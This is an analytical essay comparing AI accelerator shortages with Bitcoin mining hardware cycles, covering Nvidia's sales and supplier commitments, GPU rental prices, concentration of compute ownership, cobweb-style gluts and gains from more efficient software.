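Nvidia's sales show how quickly buyers move from one generation of chips to the next. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the similar H200, both of the Hopper generation, brought in about 80% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, made up a third of data center revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of computing revenue one quarter later. By the quarter to October 2025, Hopper brought in only about $2 billion of Nvidia's $57 billion in revenue. By then, most of Nvidia's AI revenue already came from the B300, a Blackwell upgrade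 released in mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

Rubin started more slowly as a share of sales. According to Shilov, it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, about 19% of the $107.6 billion in total data center revenue that Nvidia reported. Its share of the computing power sold was probably higher, because each generation has offered more computing per dollar.

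A rough calculation for the total stock of chips, rather than sales, gives a similar result. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Nvidia's sales that quarter averaged about 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip. If Blackwell chips matched that average, they supplied 6.9 million H100-equivalents, while the Hoppers supplied about 4 million. Nearly two-thirds of the computing power therefore came from a generation that had been shipping in quantity for only about a year. This estimate leaves out older chips and other companies' designs, but it is close to the 70% that the formula gives.

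A fault or delay in a single new design can therefore hold up most of a year's growth in AI compute.

Mining fleets are older. The growth formula implies that machines less than a year old supplied half of the network's hash rate at the end of 2023, 36% at the end of 2024 and 26% at the end of 2025. Accounting for retired machines would raise these shares, and accounting for old machines that owners switched back on would lower them.

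Efficiency data suggest that the fleet was fairly young in 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that the average machine used 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, down 24% from about 37 J/TH a year before. If new machines averaged 20 J/TH and the rest of the fleet had not changed, new machines would have to provide just over half of the hash rate. The true share was probably lower, because scrapping the worst machines also improves the average.

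Unlike AI companies, however, miners have a reserve of old machines, such as the S9. When bitcoin's price rises, they can switch these back on without waiting for new hardware.

### Earnings that pay for the next order

In a shortage, owners of efficient machines earn high margins and can spend the profits on more machines. This keeps demand high, which may prolong the shortage.

A shortage shrinks the relative advantage of new mining machines. At the 2021 peak hashprice of about $410 per PH/s per day, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, machines as efficient as the S19j Pro would earn $375 a day for each PH/s after paying for power. S9s would earn $298, or 80% as much. At the September 2020 hashprice of $70, the more efficient machines would earn $35 and the S9s would lose $42. Efficiency therefore matters most when hashprice is low and few people want to buy machines.

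New orders also reduce the margins that paid for them. Suppose hashprice is $60 per PH/s per day and hash rate then grows 30% while the total reward stays the same. Hashprice falls to $46. After electricity, daily earnings per PH/s fall 32% for the efficient S21 XP, from $43.80 to $29.95, and 43% for the older S19K Pro. Expansion hurts inefficient miners more, but it leaves all miners with less money for the next order.

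AI companies don't share a fixed reward, but their existing machines still earn too little to pay for 3.3-fold growth. According to the March 2026 interview with Patel, a gigawatt of compute rents for $10–13 billion a year and costs around $50 billion to build. A cloud company that spent all its rental income on new capacity, and nothing on electricity or staff, could grow by only 20–26% a year.

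The companies that rent the compute earn more from it, but not enough to change this result. Patel projected that Anthropic would need about $40 billion of compute to add $60 billion of revenue. If a gigawatt rents for $10 billion a year, each gigawatt would bring in about $15 billion a year, or 30% of what it costs to build.

By borrowing, a company can use future earnings to pay for an expansion now. Five years of rent at $10–13 billion a year comes to $50–65 billion, roughly the cost of the site, and Nvidia says lenders typically want such a long-term contract before they will finance a data center. Lenders must also trust the company's customer, and early in the boom they often didn't. Patel recalls that cloud companies refused for about four months to sign deals with OpenAI because it lacked the money, then changed their minds after it had raised more.

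Other money comes from outside the compute business. Nvidia expected the five largest cloud companies to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, partly from the profits of older businesses such as advertising and retail. It also estimated that venture capital investment in AI was over $400 billion in the first half of 2026, with about 70% going to compute.

Nvidia creates a more direct loop by putting some of its profit back into its customers. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for production, and its net income in the quarter to October 2026 was $65.3 billion. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in AI developers. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes guarantees of up to $105 billion on OpenAI's leases at a campus in Ohio, which will use Nvidia's chips almost exclusively. Nvidia expected the AI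 developers it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business the next year.

Nvidia's chief financial officer acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing. The payments and guarantees are documented, but their effect on the shortage has only been inferred. Some of these developers might have found the money elsewhere, and when factories are already sold out, extra funding mainly changes who gets the chips.

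Companies that ordered early also have cheaper compute. Patel says a tenant three years into a five-year contract still pays the old rent, while a competitor whose contract has just expired must pay the current one. At CoreWeave, more than 98% of compute is under contracts that average over three years. A shortage therefore raises cloud companies' income mostly on new capacity, while tenants who committed early get much of the benefit from older chips.

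### Old machines that owners keep

If old machines remain profitable, their owners have little reason to sell them, and buyers who can't get new machines can't get used ones either. Nvidia reports that customers are still using its Ampere and Hopper chips, which is consistent with this.

The effect on AI compute must be small, though. If the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, those over three years old make up about 3% of it. Even if their owners sold all of them, buyers would get only about 1% of the compute they wanted to add in the next year. A sale also only transfers a chip between owners, so it raises world capacity only if the chip was idle or its new owner uses it more.

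In mining, the 2021 shortage had the opposite effect because it brought S9s back into use. Retired machines may still be useful to someone with cheaper electricity. The firms in the Cambridge survey expected to phase out 61.8 EH/s by the end of 2024 and to repurpose or recycle 86.9% of that hardware, but the figure doesn't show how much of it would keep mining.

### How large buyers reserve the output

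TSMC decides which customers get its scarce wafers, a role that Chiam and colleagues compare to a kingmaker's. According to Patel, Nvidia was promised a large share of output because it ordered before Google and Amazon did. It signed orders it could not cancel or return, and it may have paid deposits.

Having one scarce part also helped Nvidia get others. Patel says TSMC checked whether there would be enough circuit boards and memory to turn its wafers into finished products, and Nvidia had already secured them. A competing chip was delayed by a couple of quarters, so TSMC had good reason to prefer Nvidia. This is probably the clearest case of one allocation leading to another, but the evidence comes mostly from Patel, who describes part of his account as a reconstruction from supply-chain data.

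As a result, Nvidia may get most of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity. Patel's interviewer cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it will have over 70% by 2027. Chiam and colleagues estimate that all AI uses together will take 86% that year. If both estimates are right, Nvidia will get about four-fifths of the wafers that go to AI, and Google, Amazon, AMD and everyone else will share the rest.

Google ordered late from TSMC, which was already sold out. At the time, Google had recently begun to talk about doubling its compute roughly every six months. After that shortage, it began to reserve other inputs much earlier, buying an energy company and large amounts of land with access to power, which left less for its competitors.

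Small buyers also had trouble getting chips. SemiAnalysis reported in March 2026 that it had asked every smaller cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found that other customers had already taken everything. One firm's search is limited evidence, but it is consistent with Nvidia's claim that the clouds had no spare capacity.

Large customers do not always have to pay early. Nvidia took an average of 60 days to collect payment in the quarter to July 2026, up from 45 in the previous quarter, because it had given some financially strong customers more time to pay for large orders. Those customers can reserve chips by promising to buy them. Amazon's cloud business agreed in August to take 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, or 250,000 a quarter. That is about 25% of the number Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025, or half that share if Nvidia is counting each die as a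 GPU, as it sometimes does.

Suppliers have reasons to limit their largest customers. Patel says TSMC would rather make Amazon's ordinary processors than its AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for them. Patel's interviewer suggests that Nvidia deliberately sells to many small cloud companies so that no customer becomes too powerful. Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue from the largest cloud companies grew 102% from a year earlier, while revenue from smaller clouds, industry and other data center customers grew 138%, so the largest companies' share fell from 59% to 55%.

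Some reservations also add to supply. Nvidia announced in November that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus makes substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full expansion is due in the third quarter of 2028. Other buyers can't use this capacity, but Kinsus might not have built it without Nvidia's order.

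### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% in late 2025. The estimate doesn't cover every owner.

The five companies' share of compute rose by only eight percentage points, to 71%, even though almost the whole stock was new. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year over those seven quarters, the total multiplied by about eight, so 88% of it was added after the first estimate. The five companies must have bought about 72% of those additions. That is barely above their 71% share of the stock, which can rise much further only if they buy an even larger part of each year's output.

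The increase fits the idea that large buyers crowd out small ones, but it doesn't prove it. The five companies also had the most money, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, which could also help explain the increase. Nor does ownership show who uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what these companies own, while some of the largest cloud companies rent from smaller ones to supplement their own sites.

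An early lead in compute shrinks quickly when total compute grows fast. If a company owned half of all compute and stopped buying, its share would fall to 15% after a year of 3.3-fold growth, but only to 38% after a year of 30% growth. In a fast-growing market, a company's current allocation of new chips matters much more than the chips it already owns, which may be why companies compete so hard for allocations.

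### Ordering further ahead

A buyer that wants its capacity to keep growing must already have ordered everything that it needs to receive during the wait. If its capacity is *C*, it wants to multiply that by *G* each year and the wait is *w* years, its outstanding orders must equal

*C* · (*G*^*w* − 1).

A buyer whose capacity grows 3.3-fold a year needs outstanding orders equal to 35% of its current capacity if delivery takes three months, 145% if it takes nine months, and about 500% if it takes 18 months. If its capacity grows 30% a year, it needs only 22% even with a nine-month wait.

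When the wait for delivery lengthens from three months to nine, each buyer has to place an extra six months' worth of orders at once to keep to its plans. The supplier's backlog triples, even though the buyers' plans haven't changed.

This makes the wait still longer only if factory output grows more slowly than buyers plan to grow, as in any supply-limited market. If output also grows 3.3-fold a year, factories will clear the larger backlog in nine months, as buyers expected. If output instead stays at the rate that buyers' growth requires at the start, which is 119% of their capacity per year, clearing orders worth 145% of capacity takes almost 15 months by Little's law. Buyers who learn this and plan for a 15-month wait need outstanding orders of more than three times their capacity, so the wait grows again.

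Orders can collapse in the same way. If the wait dropped from nine months to three, a buyer could place no orders for six months and still grow 3.3-fold a year, because it would already have ordered all the machines due in that time. A supplier could mistake this pause for a fall in demand.

Nvidia's own purchases are the best evidence of earlier ordering. Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* confirms that the $390 billion Shilov reported for October 2026 consists of commitments to suppliers. The table compares these commitments with Nvidia's cost for the products it sold in each quarter, which excludes its profit. The last column estimates how far ahead the commitments reach if they cover all of Nvidia's purchases and those purchases double every year.

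| End of | Supply commitments | Cost of products sold that quarter | Commitments in quarters of that cost | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 | 12 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 | 19 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 | 21 |

In six months, Nvidia appears to have gone from buying about a year ahead to almost two. Part of the increase must reflect higher prices, since Nvidia attributed most of the jump between April and July to memory, whose price was rising steeply. The commitments also extend further into the future than the table suggests, because they don't cover everything Nvidia will need. In July, $88 billion of the commitments fell in the fiscal year ending in January 2029, and only $12 billion fell later.

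Customers are also committing earlier. Nvidia's chief executive said in August that they often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. These long commitments are documented, but their connection to waiting times is inferred. Longer waits probably caused them, and they may in turn have made other buyers wait longer.

### Ordering twice to be safe

Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order may order more than they need, or place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower. Suppose a factory ships 100,000 accelerators a month and has 600,000 on order, half of them duplicates. A new customer would expect to wait six months, but once buyers cancel the duplicates, the wait falls to three. Until then, the six-month wait may persuade other buyers to place duplicate orders too.

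This can happen on a large scale. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged about three-quarters of the requests for grid connections in Texas to be phantom demand, and a place in that queue used to cost little. Chip orders are harder to duplicate because buyers often can't cancel them, as Patel describes. Suppliers also ask questions, and Google had to explain why it needed so much when its requests to TSMC rose several times in six weeks.

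Customers may still be inflating their forecasts, which cost them less than orders do. In August 2026 Nvidia expected limited supply to hold its revenue growth to about 70% in the next fiscal year, while its customers' forecasts implied 100%. Twice this year's sales is only 18% more than 1.7 times this year's sales, so if customers had exaggerated their needs by 18%, that would explain the entire gap. Fully used chips and sold-out clouds make this unlikely, and Nvidia raised its forecast in November, but nobody outside these companies can tell how much of the gap is real. Duplicate orders for AI chips are therefore plausible, but there is no direct evidence of them.

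### What restrains the largest miners

Mining companies reserve machines too. During the shortage of 2021, Bitmain doubled its prices and sold machines months before it could ship them. In *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) mention this as one reason miners can't upgrade quickly, but they argue that the largest miners don't necessarily pull further ahead.

In the model, miners first decide how much to spend on better hardware and then choose how much hash rate to run. Each miner has its own cost per hash and a limited capacity, mainly because contracts for cheap electricity cap how much power it can use. A miner runs its machines only if its cost per hash is below the reward per hash.

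Without capacity limits, the most efficient miners would expand until the reward per hash was too low for others to join. If they run out of cheap power first, less efficient miners can expand and new ones can enter. The model also predicts that hash rate rises less than in proportion to the mining reward, because more miners reach their limits as the reward grows. Capponi and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship of this kind in Bitcoin data, although slow deliveries of machines could also produce it.

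A large miner also has less to gain from each added machine. Since the total reward is fixed, some of what the new machine earns comes from the same owner's older machines. The owner's income rises by only

hashprice × (1 − its share of the network)

for each unit of hash rate it adds. A miner with 1% of the network gains 99 cents for each dollar the machine earns, while a miner with 30% gains only 70 cents.

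Better hardware helps inefficient miners most in this model, because they have the highest costs to cut. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, replacing one PH/s of S9s with S19j Pros saves $76 a day in electricity, while replacing the S19j Pros with S21 XPs saves only $19. Capponi and colleagues conclude that hardware investment raises the market share of miners who start with higher costs, and so makes mining less concentrated.

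That conclusion is less certain when machines are scarce. The model treats delays and scarcity as a cost of upgrading, but it doesn't include manufacturers, and one miner's purchases don't reduce the supply available to others. If large miners reserve most of the output, inefficient miners can't buy the hardware they need to catch up. The results are a good argument that electricity limits and a fixed reward restrain large miners, but they don't test whether prepayment gives large miners an advantage.

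Individual miners find machines hard to get even without a general shortage. In the Cambridge survey, 45% of firms rated supply bottlenecks and delivery delays as a high or very high barrier to growth. Almost as many firms cited this barrier as cited a lack of places to install machines (47%).

### When growth turns linear

If factories stop raising their output, most of these loops weaken, because new machines become a smaller part of the stock and buyers eventually plan for slower growth.

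| Loop | Evidence in AI | Evidence in mining | Under linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings pay for new orders | Documented, but outside money matters more | Added hash rate soon cuts earnings | Weaker |
| Owners keep old machines | Full use reported, effect on the shortage inferred and small | Idle machines returned in 2021 | Larger reserve of old machines |
| Large buyers reserve output | Documented, effect on ownership inferred | Advance sales documented, crowding out inferred | Early leads last longer |
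| Longer waits bring larger orders | Larger commitments documented, cause inferred | Inferred | Weaker once buyers plan for less growth |
| Buyers order twice | Inferred | Inferred | Weaker if waits shorten |

The stock of 20 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example gains 13.9 million every year. If no chips are retired, the share under a year old falls from 70% at the start to 41% after one year, 29% after two and 16% after five. Owners of the newest chips then supply a smaller share of the world's compute and collect less of the total income from it.

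A late delivery also does less harm when growth is linear. After five years of linear growth, losing a quarter of a year's additions would leave a gap of about 4% of the stock, compared with 58% under 3.3-fold growth. More than half of the chips would be over three years old. If every chip lasted exactly four years, that share would be a quarter, but keeping the oldest chips for a fifth year would still add 25% to the stock.

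Advance orders shrink only if buyers accept slower growth. With a nine-month wait, buyers who plan to add 13.9 million units a year need 10.4 million on order. If they still hope to grow 3.3-fold a year from 20 million, they need 29 million on order. A limit on factory output doesn't by itself change what buyers hope for, so the queue can keep growing for some time after capacity growth becomes linear.

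Reserving chips early may become a bigger advantage if the total stock grows linearly. A company that owned half of a stock of 20 million chips and stopped buying would still own 29% after a year of linear growth, about twice the 15% it would keep if the stock grew 3.3-fold. Competitors would need several years of allocations to catch up with it.

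## How prices, new supply and better software relieve a shortage

A shortage raises prices, and higher prices help end it. They push some buyers out of the market, give manufacturers a reason to expand, and reward anyone who gets more work from existing machines. But factories take years to build, so the extra supply can arrive after the need for it has passed.

### Who drops out first

When supply is fixed, the price rises until buyers want no more machines than exist. Suppose four companies each want 1,000 chips and owners have only 2,000 to rent. An hour on one chip earns the first company $6, the second $4, the third $2.50 and the fourth $1.50. At $2 an hour, the first three companies still want 3,000 chips in total. The rent has to rise above $2.50, at which point the third company drops out too and the first two rent all 2,000 chips.

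The buyers who earn least from a machine drop out first. In mining, those are usually the buyers with the most expensive electricity, although how much electricity prices matter depends on hashprice. At the December 2026 hashprice of $19.04, one PH/s of S21 XPs earns $9.32 a day after electricity at three cents per kilowatt-hour, but only $2.84 at five cents. The miner with cheaper power can therefore pay about three times as much for the same machine. At the 2021 peak of about $410, the same difference in power prices would have changed the earnings of S19j Pros by only 4%, so expensive electricity can't have eliminated many buyers during that shortage. Cash and an early place in the queue probably mattered more.

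Patel says many cloud companies rented out their H100 AI chips on contracts of six months to three years, and as these contracts end, the companies can offer the chips to whoever pays most. Some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years, which crowds out other customers.

Expensive chips may well push customers toward smaller AI models, though Patel's interviewer suggested that they favor the best models, and Patel agreed. The interviewer cited the Alchian-Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to two products makes the better one relatively cheaper. If apples cost $1 and $2 and a tax adds $1 to each, the better apple costs only 1.5 times as much as the other, so more people choose it. But a higher chip rent doesn't add the same cost to each model. In Patel's example, an hour on an H100 might produce a million tokens (the pieces of words that models read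 and write) with Anthropic's larger model, Opus, or two million with its smaller one, Sonnet. If the hourly rent rises from $2 to $3, a million Opus tokens go from $2 to $3 and a million Sonnet tokens from $1 to $1.50. Opus still costs twice as much, and the gap in dollars has widened.

### What renters paid

Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building, network and staff, and that it rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the rent had reached $3.28 by September 7, 2026, up 22% in a month, on an index from the trading platform Ornn. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips had reportedly turned to the older model. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) puts the rise over the year to November at nearly 60%, and says some analysts think tight credit may be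 partly responsible, since companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

No single figure is the market rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been near $2.62 in mid-September, about a week after Ornn's figure of $3.28. The two may measure different deals, but rents also change quickly, and 정 notes that Ornn's figure had ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 within 30 days.

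Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. The table combines list prices from the cloud company Nebius, reported in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, with the September readings from 정. The late-November rent for the H200 comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the rents for the two Blackwell chips come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

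| Chip | Nebius list price, September | Nebius list price from October 1 | Ornn index, September 7 | Market rent, late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $3.28 | |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $4.56 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $6.75 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | | $10.85 |

Nebius raised its price for rented memory by 41%, from $0.0032 to $0.0045 per gigabyte-hour, a bigger increase than for any of its GPUs. That price includes Nebius's own costs and profit, so it is only a rough guide to what memory makers charge. Tom's Hardware reported in October that TSMC was considering raising the price of its CoWoS packaging by 20%.

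Renters pay much less per year if they commit for longer. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts yearly revenue per megawatt at about $40 million for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months, over $20 million for recent three-year contracts at the data center company IREN, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million for several five-year contracts. Building a megawatt of capacity costs roughly $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years.

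The price gap between short and long contracts roughly indicates how long renters and owners expect the shortage to last. At $18.5 million a year, a five-year contract comes to $92.5 million. If the first year alone is worth $40 million, the renter is paying only about $13 million for each of the other four, which is close to the cost of building. This suggests that renters and owners expect scarcity prices to fade within a year or two. However, the gap may also reflect that the contracts date from different months and that owners will accept less for guaranteed income.

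### Why an old chip can gain value

Patel argues that an H100 was worth more in March 2026 than three years earlier. Normally, new chips lower the rent of old ones. Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by 50–100%, so by Patel's calculation an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 should rent for $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

That arithmetic assumes renters can get as many new chips as they want. When they can't, the rent depends on what they can earn with an old chip, and better models have raised those earnings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-4 did, so an H100 produces more tokens with it, and each token is worth more to customers. Patel guesses that GPT-4's output could have earned at most a few billion or tens of billions of dollars, while GPT-5.4's could earn more than $100 billion.

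The September rents fit this explanation. An H100 rented for more than three times the $1 that Patel calculates for an ordinary market. A B200 rented for 2.1 times as much as an H100, and Nvidia's chips averaged 2.3 H100-equivalents in late 2025, so the old chip cost renters about as much per unit of computing as the new one. In a shortage, AI chips can keep their value for longer than the roughly three years that the short seller Michael Burry has argued for.

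Patel's claim is about what the chip can earn. Patel doesn't compare market rents or give a rent for 2023, when the H100 was new and scarce. A chip's earnings can also fall. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes a steep drop in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that paid those rents and sold tokens at those prices would have had to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per chip to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. AI companies with long contracts avoid the higher rents, but the rest can't absorb such changes for long.

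### A mining machine as a bundle of options

The value of a mining machine also depends on how much bitcoin's price fluctuates, though online calculators usually assume a constant price. In *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, Yaish and Zohar (2023) instead treat a machine as a bundle of options. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a set price on a later date. Each day, a miner can exchange electricity for bitcoin or leave the machine off.

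In their example, a machine can mine one bitcoin tomorrow using $250 of electricity. Bitcoin costs $400 today, and tomorrow it will either double to $800 or halve to $200, with equal chances. The interest rate is zero. A calculator that uses today's price would value the machine at $400 − $250 = $150. If bitcoin doubles, the miner earns $550, and if it halves, the miner leaves the machine off and loses nothing. The average of these two outcomes is $275.

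Both values are wrong, because an investor can get the same result without the machine. The investor borrows $183.33, adds $183.33 of their own and buys eleven-twelfths of a bitcoin. If bitcoin doubles, the holding is worth $733.33, which leaves $550 after repaying the loan. If bitcoin halves, the holding is worth only enough to repay the loan. This investment costs the investor $183.33, so the machine must be worth the same. At any other price, a trader could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the other and make a profit without risk.

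Bigger price swings make the machine more valuable. If bitcoin could triple or fall to a third, the same method gives $237.50. If the price couldn't move, the machine would be worth $150. The owner gains more from a larger rise but doesn't lose more from a larger fall, because the machine can stay off. Even a machine that loses money today has some value. If bitcoin started at $200, mining today would lose $50, but the right to mine tomorrow would be worth $50. This is one reason miners keep old S9s in storage.

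In the example, other miners don't react to bitcoin's price. In Prat and Walter's free-entry model, miners add machines when the price rises, which soon takes away much of the existing owners' gain. An owner can keep that gain for longer when competitors can't get machines, so volatility probably adds most to a machine's value during a shortage.

Yaish and Zohar also compared real machine prices with portfolios of bitcoin and bonds designed to imitate the machines. Historically, the portfolios cost less and earned more, so Yaish and Zohar concluded that miners had overpaid. Price swings explain why a machine can cost more than a calculator suggests, but they don't justify the full price miners paid.

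### Why late supply overshoots

High prices lead producers to expand, but the new output takes time to arrive. The cobweb model shows what happens if producers assume that today's price will last. Suppose buyers want 20 million chips a year, minus one million for every $1,000 of the price. Producers plan to make 2 million, plus 0.8 million for every $1,000 of today's price, and deliver two years later. At $10,000, buyers want 10 million chips and producers plan to make the same number, so nothing changes.

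Now suppose factories can deliver only 5 million chips in the first year, which pushes the price up to $15,000.

| Year | Chips delivered (millions) | Price | Output planned for two years later (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | $15,000 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | $6,000 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 6.8 | $13,200 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 12.6 | $7,400 | 8.0 |

Each producer's decision looks sensible at the time, but together these decisions turn the shortage into a glut, and the resulting low price causes the next shortage. Each swing is 80% as large as the last because a $1,000 price change shifts planned production by 0.8 million chips and demand by one million. If producers responded more strongly than buyers, the swings would grow.

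Growing demand can absorb the extra supply. If buyers wanted 4 million more chips at every price by year 2, the 14 million chips would sell for $10,000 and there would be no glut. But real chips last several years, so a surplus can depress prices long after producers cut back.

Producers learn from such swings. ASML's suppliers, for example, are cautious, which makes the next glut smaller but prolongs the current shortage. Memory makers seem to have gone through half a cobweb cycle, from losses in 2023 to a shortage in 2026.

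### The four phases of the mining cycle

Miners also invest at today's price and receive their machines later. Leo Zhang of Alkimiya developed a description of the resulting cycle, which the investment company CoinShares adapted slightly in a June 2022 article. In CoinShares' *Cyclicality in the Bitcoin Mining Industry*, the four phases are:

| Phase | Bitcoin's price | Hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mining gold rush | Rises fast | Rises steadily, but lags behind the price |
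| Inventory flush | Falls | Keeps rising as late orders arrive |
| Shakeout | Keeps falling | Falls |
| Rebalancing | Moves in balance with hash rate | Moves in balance with the price |

The inventory flush happens because miners usually need 6 to 18 months to turn an investment decision into running machines. In the shakeout, miners with expensive power and weak finances leave first, and their machines pass to owners with lower costs. CoinShares considers 2017–2019 the clearest example. Bitcoin's price peaked around the start of 2018, but hash rate kept growing until November, when costs exceeded revenue for many miners.

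CoinShares used the phases to judge where the market stood in mid-2022. It placed the start of an inventory flush in mid-November 2021 and reported that machine prices per terahash had since fallen 39%. Manufacturers had ordered chips during the boom and were now making too many machines. CoinShares warned that a shakeout would follow if conditions persisted. Bitcoin's price kept falling, but hash rate rose 48% over 2022. A shakeout can force many miners to sell their machines without reducing hash rate by much, because the buyers may switch the machines back on.

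The next downturn mostly lacked an inventory flush. From late October 2025, difficulty fell along with bitcoin's price. Hashprice had been low even when bitcoin was at its record, so miners probably had fewer machines on order than in 2018 or 2022. The phases usefully describe the effects of late deliveries, but they don't predict whether each phase will happen or how long it will last.

### The case for and against an AI chip glut

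Investors had feared a similar glut in AI chips for months, but there was little evidence of one until November 2026. Parekh describes two early signs at SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centers in Memphis. SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It also offered about 50,000 H200s for about $5 an hour, well below the market rate, after Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on them. On Ornn's index, B300 rents had fallen 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers report that some startups seem to have rented more than they need.

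These signs are small compared with the market. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so Anthropic's 50,000 chips are about 0.3% of what was running at the end of 2025. Rents had also risen so steeply that they remained high after the drop. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and that cloud companies could recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. Part of the recent dip may come from new American rules that stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Those chips may become available to other renters, which would lower rents without changing the world's supply.

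Long contracts make a sudden collapse less likely because owners keep receiving rent even if the market weakens. Patel says most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year deals, and CoreWeave also relies on long contracts. But tenants who don't need the chips can still rent them to others, so long contracts don't keep the surplus off the market. SpaceX has less protection because its tenants can leave on 90 days' notice. Contracts may also end before the owner has repaid the loan. CoreWeave, for example, has about five years to repay a $2.6 billion loan backed by customer contracts that average about three years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*).

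Fast-growing demand is the better argument against a glut, because it can absorb extra supply, as in the cobweb example. Demand will have to grow quickly to do so. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is 43% higher than the 2026 figure, and the average chip will also be more powerful. Phillips reports that AI use has surged but that spending on it has slowed sharply because tokens are much cheaper. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

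A glut is more likely because the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute watch the same rents and expand at the same time, so their mistakes add up instead of canceling out. Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its customers, so a fall in demand would hurt both Nvidia and its customers. If customers have exaggerated their needs or placed duplicate orders, true demand is lower than it looks.

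An AI chip glut could push prices further below cost than a mining glut does. When hashprice falls, miners turn off their least efficient machines and the others earn more. But electricity makes up only about 10 cents of an H100's hourly cost of $1.40, by Patel's figures, so rents could fall a long way before owners switched off chips to save electricity. An owner who has already paid for the chip would rather rent it out for 50 cents an hour than leave it idle. Cheap compute might, however, attract new customers, which cheap hash rate can't do.

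In early December 2026, the market was still short of chips. H100s rented for about twice what they cost, and the main change was that the premium for short contracts had shrunk. A glut is more likely in late 2027 and 2028, when the factory space planned during the shortage opens.

### More work from the same chips

AI companies can also get more work from the chips they have, for example by making inference, the running of a finished model, more efficient. A chip can answer many users at once, reading the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, and it can use numbers with fewer bits. Companies can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or send easy questions to a cheap model. Kharazian says businesses can get a lot done with fairly cheap models.

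Training has also become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs only a sixth as much compute to match last year's result.

This gain is larger than the recent growth in hardware. If the sixfold yearly gain also applied to running models, which is far from certain, 3.3-fold growth in chips would allow about 20 times as much work of the same quality after a year. If chip additions stayed at 13.9 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would grow 1.7-fold in the first year, and the same software gain would allow about 10 times as much work.

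Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A limited supply of chips therefore would not necessarily stop models from improving.

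Better software can't fully replace hardware, though. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find and test more efficient methods, so a chip shortage could slow the software progress that relieves it.

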